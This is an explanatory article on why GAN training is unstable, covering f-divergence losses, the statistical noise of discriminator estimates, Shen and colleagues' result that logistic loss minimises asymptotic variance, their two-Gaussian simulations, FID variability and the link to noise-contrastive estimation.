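# Why GAN training is unstable: noisy discriminators, f-divergence losses and differences between repeated runs

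## How a GAN estimates the distance between data and model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a model that produces new samples resembling a given set of data, most often images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two neural networks against each other. The *generator* turns a vector of random numbers into a sample. The *discriminator* takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the data rather than from the generator. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting the generator so that the current discriminator assigns the generator's samples a higher probability of being data.

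A GAN's generator is easy to sample from, but its density has no usable formula, so nobody can compute how probable it makes a given image. This rules out maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. GANs instead use a discriminator, which estimates from samples alone how far the generator's distribution is from the data.

GAN training is unstable partly because the discriminator learns from a limited number of samples, and its errors carry over to the generator. Some of the instability would remain even with unlimited data. To separate these two sources, we need to know exactly what the discriminator estimates.

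### The objective and the ideal discriminator

Let $p^*$ be the density of the data and $p_\theta$ the density of the generator's samples, where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the discriminator assigns to "$x$ is real". The original GAN objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\ln c(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\ln(1-c(x))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the distribution in its subscript. The value is high when $c$ is near 1 on real samples and near 0 on generated ones.

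In practice, each round starts with a minibatch, a small random batch of real samples and an equal number of generated ones. One gradient step on this minibatch updates the discriminator, then one gradient step on a fresh batch of random inputs updates the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator steps per generator step but used one, which takes the least computation. Fully optimising the discriminator each round would take too much computation and, on a finite data set, cause overfitting. They hoped the discriminator would stay close to its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly.

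What that optimum is takes two lines to derive. For a fixed generator the objective equals

$$\int \big[\,p^*(x)\ln c(x) + p_\theta(x)\ln(1-c(x))\,\big]\,dx,$$

and since $c$ can take any value at each $x$, one can maximise the integrand point by point. Setting the derivative $p^*/c - p_\theta/(1-c)$ to zero gives

$$c(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(x)+p_\theta(x)}.$$

Where the data are three times as dense as the generated samples, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.75. Its output therefore encodes the density ratio $r(x) = p^*(x)/p_\theta(x)$. If $D$ is the discriminator's output before it is converted to a probability $c = 1/(1+e^{-D})$, the ideal $D$ is $\ln r(x)$, which is positive where the generator produces too few samples and negative where it produces too many.

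Substituting the ideal discriminator back into the objective gives

$$-\ln 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q), \qquad q = \tfrac12(p^*+p_\theta),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\int a\ln(a/b)\,dx$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure in information theory of how far $b$ is from $a$. Half the sum of those two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), so the objective equals $-\ln 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}$. JS is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$. With an ideal discriminator, then, the generator minimises a genuine distance to the data.

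Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that this procedure converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates act directly on the density $p_\theta$. Real training meets neither condition, because it takes one discriminator step at a time and updates network parameters, which affect the density in complicated ways.

Ordinary use also departs from the theorem in the generator's loss. Early in training, when generated samples are obviously fake, $\ln(1-c)$ is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. The 2014 paper therefore recommends that the generator maximise $\ln c$ on its samples instead, which is called the "non-saturating" loss. This keeps the same fixed point but changes the divergence. Shannon (2020) points out in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* that the non-saturating loss approximately minimises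 a softened form of reverse KL, proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, rather than JS.

### A family of divergences

JS is one member of a large family. Given a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the f-divergence between data and model is

$$D_f(p^*,p_\theta) = \int p^*(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p^*(x)}\right)dx .$$

The argument of $f$ is the model's density divided by the data's, or $1/r$. Because $f$ is convex, the divergence is never negative, and if $f$ is strictly convex, the divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. Papers differ on which density goes in the numerator, so $f(u)=u\ln u$ is listed as KL in some and as reverse KL in others.

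Choosing $f(u)=-\ln u$ gives forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$, the divergence behind maximum likelihood. It grows without limit when the generator misses a region where data occur. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data})$, instead penalises samples in places where data never occur. JS and the squared Hellinger distance, $\int(\sqrt{p^*}-\sqrt{p_\theta})^2dx$, lie between the two KLs in the sense that, after rescaling, their second derivatives of $f$ are means of those for the KLs. Shannon notes that the mean is harmonic for JS and geometric for squared Hellinger.

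Different f-divergences can give different values for the same data and model. Suppose the data consist of two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then forward KL is 0.511, reverse KL is 0.368, squared Hellinger is 0.211 and twice JS is 0.203. When data and model are close, all f-divergences agree up to a constant factor.

The choice of divergence also affects where training should end up. If some setting of $\theta$ reproduces the data exactly, all of these divergences have their minimum there. Otherwise the model is *misspecified*, and the best approximation depends on the divergence. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) confirmed this by fitting a single bell curve to a mixture of several.

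### The lower bound

The definition of $D_f$ contains two densities that nobody can evaluate. Several years before GANs existed, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008) showed how to estimate $D_f$ from samples in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*. Their method uses the convex conjugate of $f$, $g(v)=\sup_u\{uv-f(u)\}$. If $f$ is convex and lower semicontinuous, taking the conjugate twice returns $f$, so $f(u)=\sup_v\{uv-g(v)\}$. Geometrically, a convex curve is the upper edge of all its tangent lines, and $v$ is the slope of a tangent line.

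Now put $u=p_\theta(x)/p^*(x)$ and pick some slope $V(x)$ at each point, not necessarily the best one:

$$D_f = \int p^*\,\sup_v\Big\{v\,\frac{p_\theta}{p^*}-g(v)\Big\}dx \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[V(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[g(V(x))].$$

The ratio has cancelled. The right-hand side contains only averages over the two distributions, and samples can approximate those.

For a differentiable $f$, the bound is tight exactly when $V(x)=f'(p_\theta(x)/p^*(x))$, the slope of the tangent to $f$ at the true ratio. It may be loose because $V$ is restricted to a limited class of functions. Nowozin and colleagues give this reason and a second one, the exchange of supremum and integral, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that the exchange introduces no gap when $V$ ranges over all measurable functions.

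An f-GAN uses this bound as a training objective. The discriminator maximises the right-hand side over $V$, which tightens the bound, and the generator minimises the same expression over $\theta$. Since $g$ is finite only for some slopes, a final function must map the discriminator's raw output $D$ to a permitted value of $V$. A natural choice is $V=f'(e^{-D})$ with $D$ unrestricted, because the bound is then tight when $D=\ln r$.

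For forward KL the calculation is short. With $f(u)=-\ln u$ the conjugate is $g(v)=-1-\ln(-v)$ for negative $v$, and $V=-e^{D}$. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)\;\ge\; 1+\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[e^{D(x)}].$$

In the two-outcome case above, the ideal $D$ is $\ln(5/9)$ on one outcome and $\ln 5$ on the other, and the bound gives 0.511, the exact divergence. If the discriminator outputs half these values, the bound falls to 0.361, and if it outputs zero everywhere, the bound is 0. A poor discriminator therefore makes the generator look better than it is, at least when the averages are exact.

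Shen, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of f-divergence GAN*, write the discriminator's side of f-GAN as a loss to minimise, with one term averaged over real samples and another over generated samples. Leaving out additive constants, the four common cases are:

| Divergence | $f(u)$, with $u=p_\theta/p^*$ | Loss on a real sample | Loss on a generated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
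| Forward KL | $-\ln u$ | $-D$ | $e^{D}$ |
| Reverse KL | $u\ln u$ | $e^{-D}$ | $D$ |
| JS (times 2) | $u\ln u-(u+1)\ln\frac{1+u}{2}$ | $\ln(1+e^{-D})$ | $\ln(1+e^{D})$ |
| Squared Hellinger | $(\sqrt u-1)^2$ | $e^{-D/2}$ | $e^{D/2}$ |

The JS row gives the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class classification, with real and generated samples given equal total weight. This loss is the original GAN objective with the sign reversed.

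All four losses have the same ideal solution. For forward KL, setting the derivative at a point $x$ to zero gives $-p^*+p_\theta e^{D}=0$. For reverse KL it gives $-p^*e^{-D}+p_\theta=0$. Both simplify to $e^{D}=p^*/p_\theta$, as do the other two rows. With unlimited data and an unrestricted discriminator, fitting $D$ with any of these losses would give $\ln r$. With finite samples, the four losses give estimates with different amounts of noise.

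Recent papers still use this construction. *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* (2026) builds GAN losses from the same definition and bound, and *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses the bound to evaluate generative models.

### Where finite samples enter

Everything so far used exact averages. Actual training replaces them with sample averages.

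The real data are a fixed set of $n$ samples. Training longer doesn't average out accidents of that set, such as a rare type of image that happens to be missing, because they are present at every step. The generator, however, can always produce more samples. The analysis by Shen and colleagues uses $m=\lambda n$ generated samples, where the choice of sampling ratio $\lambda$ is limited only by available compute.

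Each training step uses far fewer samples than either total. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) describe each minibatch gradient, for both the discriminator and the generator, as the true gradient plus a random error in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. This error changes at every step, so small learning rates can average much of it out.

The discriminator is also never exactly optimal, even for the samples it has seen. Shannon lists three causes: the network may be unable to represent $\ln r$, optimisation may stop at a local optimum, and the fit may follow quirks of a finite sample. The remedies conflict. Nguyen and colleagues require a class of functions rich enough to contain the true ratio but not so large that estimation becomes impossible. Even in favourable conditions, the ratio is hard to learn. For ratios with smoothness $\alpha$ in $d$ dimensions, where $\alpha>d/2$,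 the error in their estimate of the ratio shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$, while the error in the KL divergence shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. With $\alpha=d$, halving the error takes eight times the data for the ratio and four times for the divergence. This matters for GANs because the generator's gradient depends on the shape of the ratio, so a good estimate of the overall distance isn't enough.

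The lower bound holds for exact averages, but a discriminator fitted and scored on the same finite samples can overestimate the divergence. Suppose the generator is already perfect, so the true divergence is zero. The discriminator $D=0$ scores zero on any sample, so the best-fitting discriminator scores at least zero, and almost always more, because two finite samples from the same distribution differ. Training then pushes the generator away from the correct distribution.

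### Efficiency and asymptotic variance

The noise of different estimators can be compared using their *asymptotic variance*, which is the limit of $n$ times the estimator's variance as the sample size $n$ grows. For example, if single observations have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $n$ independent observations has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Multiplying by $n$ removes the dependence on sample size, so the asymptotic variance of the sample mean is $\sigma^2$.

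For data from a normal distribution, the sample median converges to the same number as the mean, but its asymptotic variance is $\pi\sigma^2/2$, about $1.57\sigma^2$, so it needs 57% more data to reach the same precision. No well-behaved estimator has a lower asymptotic variance than the mean here, so the mean is *statistically efficient*, and the median has an efficiency of $1/1.57$, or 64%.

Efficiency depends on the distribution, though. If 2% of the observations have ten times the usual standard deviation, the median becomes more efficient than the mean, with an asymptotic variance of about $1.63\sigma^2$ compared with $2.98\sigma^2$.

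Like the mean and the median, the four discriminator losses have the same target but different precision. Shen and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the error in a discriminator's parameters, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows. With many parameters, the asymptotic variance is a matrix. The theorem assumes that the discriminator can represent $\ln r$ and that training finds the exact minimum of the sample loss, so it describes only sampling noise.

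### Scoring the result

For deep image generators there is no known optimum against which to measure error, and most studies report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of a late layer. They then computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set:

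$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature this would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower is better.

FID is itself an estimate, and even a perfect generator would not score zero on a sample of 10,000 images. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared 10,000 real images with 10,000 other real images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and obtained an average FID of 5.19. The score varied little, so large differences between trained models are unlikely to come from the scoring. They also found that FID rises sharply when whole classes are missing, but that it can't detect copying, so a model that stored the training images would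 score perfectly.

FID also doesn't always follow the quality of individual images. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) calls it a de facto standard, but describes settings in which running a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise in steps) for more steps improves a learned score of image quality and worsens FID. In one comparison, a single direction among 2,048 features accounted for 24% of the distance. A spread in FID between runs is therefore good evidence that the runs differ, but weaker evidence about which images a person would prefer.

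### Four things called instability

Papers use "unstable" for at least four different problems, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

A run can *diverge*, meaning that it improves for a while and then gets worse without recovering. When Heusel and colleagues trained a convolutional GAN on celebrity faces with a single learning rate for both networks, every run diverged, although the best FID was a respectable 21.4, reached after 70,000 updates. Divergence still occurs in *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026), where the baseline, a GAN-trained diffusion model, lowers its FID at first and begins to diverge after about 1.3 million steps. The paper suggests that the real-or-fake objective is probably the cause, but a single comparison between a baseline and the paper's own method can't establish that.

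A run can also *oscillate*, coming close to a solution and leaving it again. Heusel and colleagues note that when both networks learn at the same rate, training has been proven only to keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that neighbourhood may be very large. The quality of the final model then depends on when training stops.

*Lost modes* are a different kind of failure. A mode is a cluster in the data, such as one of the ten digits in a set of handwritten numerals, and a generator can produce excellent samples from some clusters and none from others. The 2014 paper warned that this could result from training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, and called it "the Helvetica scenario". It is now usually called mode collapse, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes it as the central concern with adversarial training. Training can lose modes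 without looking unstable, since the loss curve can be smooth and every repeated run could lose the same modes.

Finally, *repeated runs can differ*. Training again with the same recipe can produce a better or worse generator, even if each run was smooth. The source of the difference depends on what changed between runs. A new random seed alters the initial weights and possibly the order of the batches. A new data set of the same size also alters the sample from which the discriminator estimates the ratio. The asymptotic variance above describes the spread over new samples, real and generated, but most deep-learning experiments change only the seed.

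The coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, puts such spreads on a common scale. Lucic and colleagues retrained their best models 50 times with new initial weights, and the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10 had a mean FID of 58.5 with a standard deviation of 1.9, for a CoV of 3.2%. A practitioner might see more variation, because the study leaves out outlier runs, usually severe mode collapses or training failures, and takes the best FID reached during each run, so late divergence doesn't count. The CoV also depends on how good the model is, because a standard deviation of 1 is 2% of an FID of 50 but 20% of an FID of 5.

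## Why the choice of loss makes a discriminator more or less noisy

Discriminators trained with any of the four f-GAN losses estimate $\ln r$, but with limited data some losses give far noisier estimates than others. Shen and colleagues study this difference by holding the generator fixed. Training the discriminator is then an ordinary statistical problem of estimating one function, $\ln r$, from $n$ real samples and $m=\lambda n$ generated ones.

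### The variance of a fitted discriminator

Suppose the discriminator has a finite list of parameters $\psi$, and some value $\psi^*$ makes $D$ equal to $\ln r$ exactly. Training returns the estimate $\hat\psi$ that minimises the loss on the samples. For large $n$,

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\psi-\psi^*)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;H^{-1}VH^{-1}\big).$$

With a single parameter, the variance is $V/H^2$. At $\psi^*$ the exact loss has zero slope, but the loss on a finite sample has a small random slope $S$ with variance $V/n$. The slope changes at rate $H$, so the sample loss reaches its minimum, where the slope is zero, at about $\psi^* - S/H$. The error is therefore about $-S/H$, which has variance $V/(nH^2)$.

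$V$ measures how much the slope of the loss at the correct $\psi$ varies from sample to sample, and $H$ measures curvature, which is how fast the loss rises as $\psi$ moves away from the correct value. With several parameters, both are matrices. $V$ is the sum of a term for the real samples and a term for the generated samples. The second term is divided by $\lambda$ because there are $\lambda$ times as many generated samples as real ones.

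Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies $H$ by 10 and $V$ by 100, which leaves $H^{-1}VH^{-1}$ unchanged. Only the shape of the loss matters.

### Each loss is a way of weighting samples

Write $g(x)$ for the derivative of $D(x)$ with respect to $\psi$. Setting the derivative of the sample loss to zero gives, for every loss considered here, an equation of the form

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,g(x_i)\;=\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(\tilde x_j)\,w(\tilde x_j)\,g(\tilde x_j),$$

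where the $x_i$ are real, the $\tilde x_j$ are generated, and $r=e^{D}$ is the fitted ratio. The discriminator adjusts itself until a weighted average of $g$ agrees on the two sides. The losses differ only in the weight $w$:

| Loss | Weight on a real sample, $w$ | Weight on a generated sample, $rw$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $1$ | $r$ |
| Reverse KL | $1/r$ | $1$ |
| JS | $1/(1+r)$ | $r/(1+r)$ |
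| Squared Hellinger | $1/(2\sqrt r)$ | $\sqrt r/2$ |
| Logistic, sampling ratio $\lambda$ | $1/(1+r/\lambda)$ | $r/(1+r/\lambda)$ |

The last row comes from maximum likelihood. Pool the samples and label each one real or generated. Generated samples outnumber real ones by $\lambda$ to 1, so a sample at $x$ is real with probability $1/(1+\lambda e^{-D(x)})$. The loss is minus the log-probability of the labels, divided by $n$:

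$$\frac1n\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\big(1+\lambda e^{-D(x_i)}\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln\big(1+e^{D(\tilde x_j)}/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

At $\lambda=1$ the likelihood loss equals the JS loss. At any other $\lambda$ the two differ, because the JS loss gives the two groups equal total weight while the likelihood counts every sample once.

Putting the weights into $H$ and $V$ gives the part of the asymptotic variance that depends on the loss. For one parameter it is

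$$\frac{\mathbb E_{p^*}\big[w^2\,(1+r/\lambda)\,g^2\big]}{\big(\mathbb E_{p^*}[w\,g^2]\big)^2}.$$

In the factor $1+r/\lambda$, the 1 represents noise from the real samples and $r/\lambda$ represents noise from the generated ones. Where $r$ is large, there are few generated samples and they give a poor estimate of the ratio, so a good loss should put less weight there.

How much less follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

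$$\big(\mathbb E_{p^*}[w g^2]\big)^2\;\le\;\mathbb E_{p^*}\big[w^2(1+r/\lambda)g^2\big]\;\mathbb E_{p^*}\Big[\frac{g^2}{1+r/\lambda}\Big].$$

No weighting can therefore bring the variance below $1/\mathbb E_{p^*}[g^2/(1+r/\lambda)]$. The logistic loss attains this bound because its weight is proportional to $1/(1+r/\lambda)$. Shen and colleagues prove the result for each loss separately, using a matrix version of the same inequality.

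The general theory of maximum likelihood gives the same result. For a likelihood, the variance of the slope equals the curvature, so $H^{-1}VH^{-1}$ simplifies to $H^{-1}$. The same simplification applies here because the logistic weight satisfies $w^2(1+r/\lambda)=w$. The only difference is a correction to the constant term of $D$, which is the same for all the losses.

With either KL loss, one stray sample can get enough weight to move the whole fit. The forward-KL loss gives a weight of 100 to a generated sample at a point where $r=100$, and the reverse-KL loss gives the same weight to a real sample at a point where $r=0.01$. With $\lambda=10$, the logistic loss gives that generated sample a weight of 9.1. Its weights never exceed 10 for generated samples or 1 for real ones.

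This optimality result is older than GANs. Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2010), in *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models*, credit it to Qin, who proved that the logistic likelihood has the smallest asymptotic variance of all estimators that balance weighted averages as above. An f-GAN estimates the value of the divergence with the conjugate form, the lower bound that gives it its objective. Kanamori and colleagues themselves show that this form reaches the minimum variance only when the divergence and the ratio model satisfy an extra condition. An estimator that fits the ratio by logistic likelihood and then averages $f$ over both samples, with suitable weights, reaches the minimum without that condition.

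### Theorem 11 and Proposition 12

Shen and colleagues' Theorem 11 applies this to GANs. For $1<\lambda<\infty$, the logistic loss gives a smaller asymptotic variance matrix than the f-GAN loss for forward KL, reverse KL, JS or squared Hellinger. "Smaller" means that every linear combination of the discriminator's parameters has a lower variance. The theorem has four main conditions:

- No setting of the generator reproduces the data distribution.
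- The discriminator class contains $\ln r$, and the loss has a unique, properly curved minimum there.
- Training finds the minimum of the sample loss, and this converges to the right answer as $n$ grows.
- All the asymptotic variances are finite.

The condition on the generator is needed because a perfect generator has $r=1$ everywhere, which makes all the weights constant and gives all the losses the same variance. A generator that could match the data still has $r\neq1$ until it does, so the comparison also applies during training.

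The discriminator can be right even when the generator is wrong, because requiring a right discriminator is a weaker assumption than requiring a right generator. Shen and colleagues compare this with linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance. That model makes the log density ratio linear, but many pairs of non-Gaussian distributions also have a linear log ratio.

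The theorem's claim of a strict improvement is slightly too strong. If the discriminator in the two-outcome example has a separate free value for each outcome, the balance equation sets $w$ times the outcome's frequency among real samples equal to $rw$ times its frequency among generated samples. The weight $w$ cancels, so every loss gives the same estimate, the ratio of the two observed frequencies. The choice of loss matters when the discriminator shares parameters across regions with different ratios, because it has to trade a better fit in one region against a worse fit in another.

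By Proposition 12, as the number of generated samples grows, the variance gap between the forward-KL and logistic losses shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$, while the gap for reverse KL, JS and squared Hellinger settles above zero. This is because the logistic weight $1/(1+r/\lambda)$ tends to 1, the forward-KL weight, as $\lambda\to\infty$. The other three weights don't depend on $\lambda$, so they don't approach the logistic weight as more samples are generated.

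### The two-Gaussian simulation

To test the theory, Shen and colleagues used a problem with a known answer. The "real" data come from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin with variance 0.1 in each direction, and the "generated" data come from a Gaussian centred at $(\mu,\mu)$ with variance 0.05. The true log ratio is quadratic,

$$\ln r(x)=\ln\tfrac12+20\mu^2-20\mu\,(x_1+x_2)+5\,(x_1^2+x_2^2),$$

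and the discriminator is a general quadratic with six coefficients, so it can represent $\ln r$ exactly. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=10$, they drew new real and generated samples 500 times, fitted the discriminator with each loss, and added up the variances of the six coefficients:

| Separation $\mu$ | Logistic | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
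| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.179 | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.681 | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.096 | 2.60 | 0.345 | 0.138 | 0.126 |
| 0.4 | 0.175 | 9.64 | 1.44 | 0.246 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.382 | 26.6 | 9.13 | 0.679 | 0.707 |

The true coefficients at $\mu=0.5$ are about 4.3, −10, −10, 5, 5 and 0. Estimates from the logistic loss are typically a distance of 0.6 from these values. Estimates from the forward-KL loss scatter by about 5 and are also badly biased, with a summed squared bias of 16.4, compared with 0.0004 for the logistic loss. Shen and colleagues describe the biases as much smaller than the variances, but that is not true of the forward-KL loss here.

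The logistic loss does best in every row, as the theorem predicts. But its margins over JS and squared Hellinger are modest, at 20% and 7% for $\mu=0$ and a little under a factor of two for $\mu=0.5$. Because the original GAN uses the JS loss, these results are much weaker evidence against it than against f-GANs built on either KL divergence.

In a second experiment they fixed $n=1{,}000$ and raised $\lambda$:

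| Sampling ratio $\lambda$ | Logistic | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 16.3 | 2.29 | 1.84 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 0.626 | 3.07 | 1.33 | 0.869 | 0.698 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.913 | 1.31 | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| 1,000 | 0.290 | 0.464 | 1.30 | 0.698 | 0.523 |
| 10,000 | 0.241 | 0.286 | 1.28 | 0.689 | 0.513 |
| 50,000 | 0.242 | 0.252 | 1.25 | 0.679 | 0.513 |

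The JS and logistic columns agree at $\lambda=1$, as they must. By $\lambda=50{,}000$, forward KL almost equals the logistic figure, while reverse KL, JS and squared Hellinger have levelled off at roughly five, three and two times that figure, respectively.

A hand calculation also supports the logistic column. As $\lambda\to\infty$, the asymptotic variance for the logistic loss depends only on the real Gaussian. It is 1 for the constant term, 10 for each linear term, 50 for each square and 100 for the product $x_1x_2$, which add up to 221. Dividing by $n=1{,}000$ gives 0.221, close to the simulated 0.242.

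### Why the forward-KL column needs a different reading

The theorem assumes finite variances, and in this example the forward-KL loss doesn't have one. Its $V$ contains the term

$$\frac1\lambda\int\frac{p^*(x)^2}{p_\theta(x)}\,g(x)g(x)^\top dx .$$

The constant term of $D$ has $g=1$, so the integral of $p^{*2}/p_\theta$ has to be finite. But

$$\frac{p^*(x)^2}{p_\theta(x)}\;\propto\;\frac{e^{-10(x_1^2+x_2^2)}}{e^{-10[(x_1-\mu)^2+(x_2-\mu)^2]}}\;\propto\;e^{-20\mu(x_1+x_2)}.$$

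The quadratic terms cancel, leaving an integrand that is constant if $\mu=0$ and otherwise grows exponentially in one direction. Its integral over the plane is infinite in both cases. In general, the integral for two such Gaussians converges only if the data variance is less than twice the generator variance, and Shen and colleagues set it to exactly twice.

The failure is mild because the example is exactly on the boundary. At $\mu=0$, a generated sample has a ratio above $t$ with probability $1/(4t^2)$, for any $t\ge\frac12$. The average ratio is 1, but the average squared ratio diverges, though only logarithmically. Among the 100,000 generated samples in one repetition, the largest ratio usually exceeds 100, and the forward-KL loss gives that sample a correspondingly large weight.

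The simulations show this effect. If an estimator has a finite asymptotic variance, $n$ times its variance should approach a constant as $n$ grows. The paper doesn't give the separation for the second experiment, but its $\lambda=10$ row fits $\mu=0.2$, which allows a comparison between $n=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$. For the logistic loss, $n$ times the variance is 626 at the smaller sample size and 627 at the larger. It changes by less than 10% for reverse KL, JS and squared Hellinger, but rises from 3,074 to 6,809 for forward KL.

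So the forward-KL figures apply only to particular sample sizes and don't approximate a constant of the method. The variance of forward KL still falls as $n$ grows, but more slowly than $1/n$, with ten times the data cutting it by a factor of 4.5. Forward KL still ranks last, since an infinite asymptotic variance is worse than a finite one. The ratio of 70 between forward KL and logistic loss at $\mu=0.5$ isn't a general result, because it would be different at another $n$ and may depend heavily on a few extreme repetitions.

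The column can still catch up at high $\lambda$, even though Proposition 12 doesn't strictly apply. With $n$ fixed, adding generated samples averages out their part of the loss, and this averaging needs only a finite mean. However, the $1/\lambda$ rate doesn't carry over.

The example's setup also favours reverse KL over forward KL. The real data are more spread out than the generated data, so the ratio becomes very large in the tails, which affects the forward-KL loss most. If the generator had at least twice the variance of the data, $\int p_\theta^2/p^*$ would diverge instead, and the reverse-KL loss would be the one with infinite variance. The case simulated here resembles a generator that misses part of the data, while the opposite case resembles one that produces samples where no data occur.

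### Adversarial Gradient Estimation

The remedy that Shen and colleagues propose is to stop using the divergence to choose the discriminator's loss. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Estimation (AGE), always fits $D$ by logistic loss and brings the divergence in only when it updates the generator. (The name was already in use in the title of *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020).)

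This works because the gradients of all f-divergences have the same form. Let $G_\theta(z)$ be the sample that the generator makes from the random input $z$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta D_f(p^*,p_\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_z\Big[s\big(G_\theta(z)\big)\;\nabla_\theta G_\theta(z)^\top\;\nabla_x \ln r\big(G_\theta(z)\big)\Big],\qquad s=\frac{f''(1/r)}{r}.$$

Each generated sample should move in the direction that increases $\ln r$, towards regions where the generator produces too few samples. The divergence only sets how much each sample counts, through the factor $s$, which is $r$ for forward KL, 1 for reverse KL, $r/(1+r)$ for JS and $\sqrt r/2$ for squared Hellinger.

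One round of AGE generates $m$ samples, fits $D$ to them and the real data by logistic loss, substitutes $D$ for $\ln r$ in the formula, and takes a gradient step on the generator. An f-GAN for the same divergence takes the same generator step when given the same $D$. The two methods differ only in the loss used to train $D$, and for JS with $\lambda=1$ that loss is also the same. A less noisy discriminator should also make the generator less noisy, though showing this requires a separate argument. For forward KL, AGE doesn't remove the exponential entirely, because the generator's step still weights each sample by $e^{D}$.

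Shen and colleagues tried AGE on one set of real images, CelebA, 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces, which they cropped and reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They trained AGE and an f-GAN for about 50 epochs (passes through the data) with forward KL as the objective. Both used the same network design, based on the image GANs BigGAN and SAGAN, with $\lambda=10$ and minibatches of 200. AGE had the better FID, 36.9 compared with 46.4 for the f-GAN. The f-GAN's samples also looked worse, and more of them were collapsed.

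A gap of 9.5 points is large compared with the 3.2% run-to-run variation that Lucic and colleagues measured for a different GAN. But a GAN trained with the forward-KL loss could easily vary more than that, and Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also chose the divergence for which the theory predicts the most trouble. The experiment suggests that AGE is the better choice for minimising forward KL. It doesn't compare AGE with the original GAN loss, so it gives no reason to expect an improvement on what most practitioners already do.

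### Noise-contrastive estimation

Much of this theory came from a different problem, that of fitting a density known only up to a constant factor. Maximum likelihood needs the constant, which is often too expensive to compute. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed getting around this with a classifier. Draw artificial samples from a known "noise" density $p_n$, and train a logistic classifier to tell them from the data, with

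$$D(x)=\ln p_{\text{model}}(x)-\ln p_n(x).$$

The unknown constant becomes one more parameter. Since the best $D$ is the true log ratio and $p_n$ is known, fitting the classifier also fits the density.

Their longer account, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), derives an asymptotic variance with the same weight, $1/(1+r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is now the data density divided by the noise density. For a model that is already normalised, noise-contrastive estimation becomes as efficient as maximum likelihood as $\lambda\to\infty$, whatever the noise distribution. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the estimator's variance is $1+1/\lambda$ times the maximum-likelihood variance, which is double at $\lambda=1$ and 10% higher at $\lambda=10$.

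Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore advise making the noise resemble the data and using as much of it as is practical. The advice to make the noise resemble the data was an intuition with only partial support, and *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) shows that the data distribution is generally not the best noise. It is still a safe choice, because the factor $1+1/\lambda$ limits the loss of accuracy.

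A GAN's discriminator does the same classification as in noise-contrastive estimation, with the generator supplying the noise. But the generator's density has no formula and changes throughout training, and the generator also has to learn from the fitted classifier. Results on noise-contrastive estimation therefore apply to the discriminator only while the generator is held fixed.

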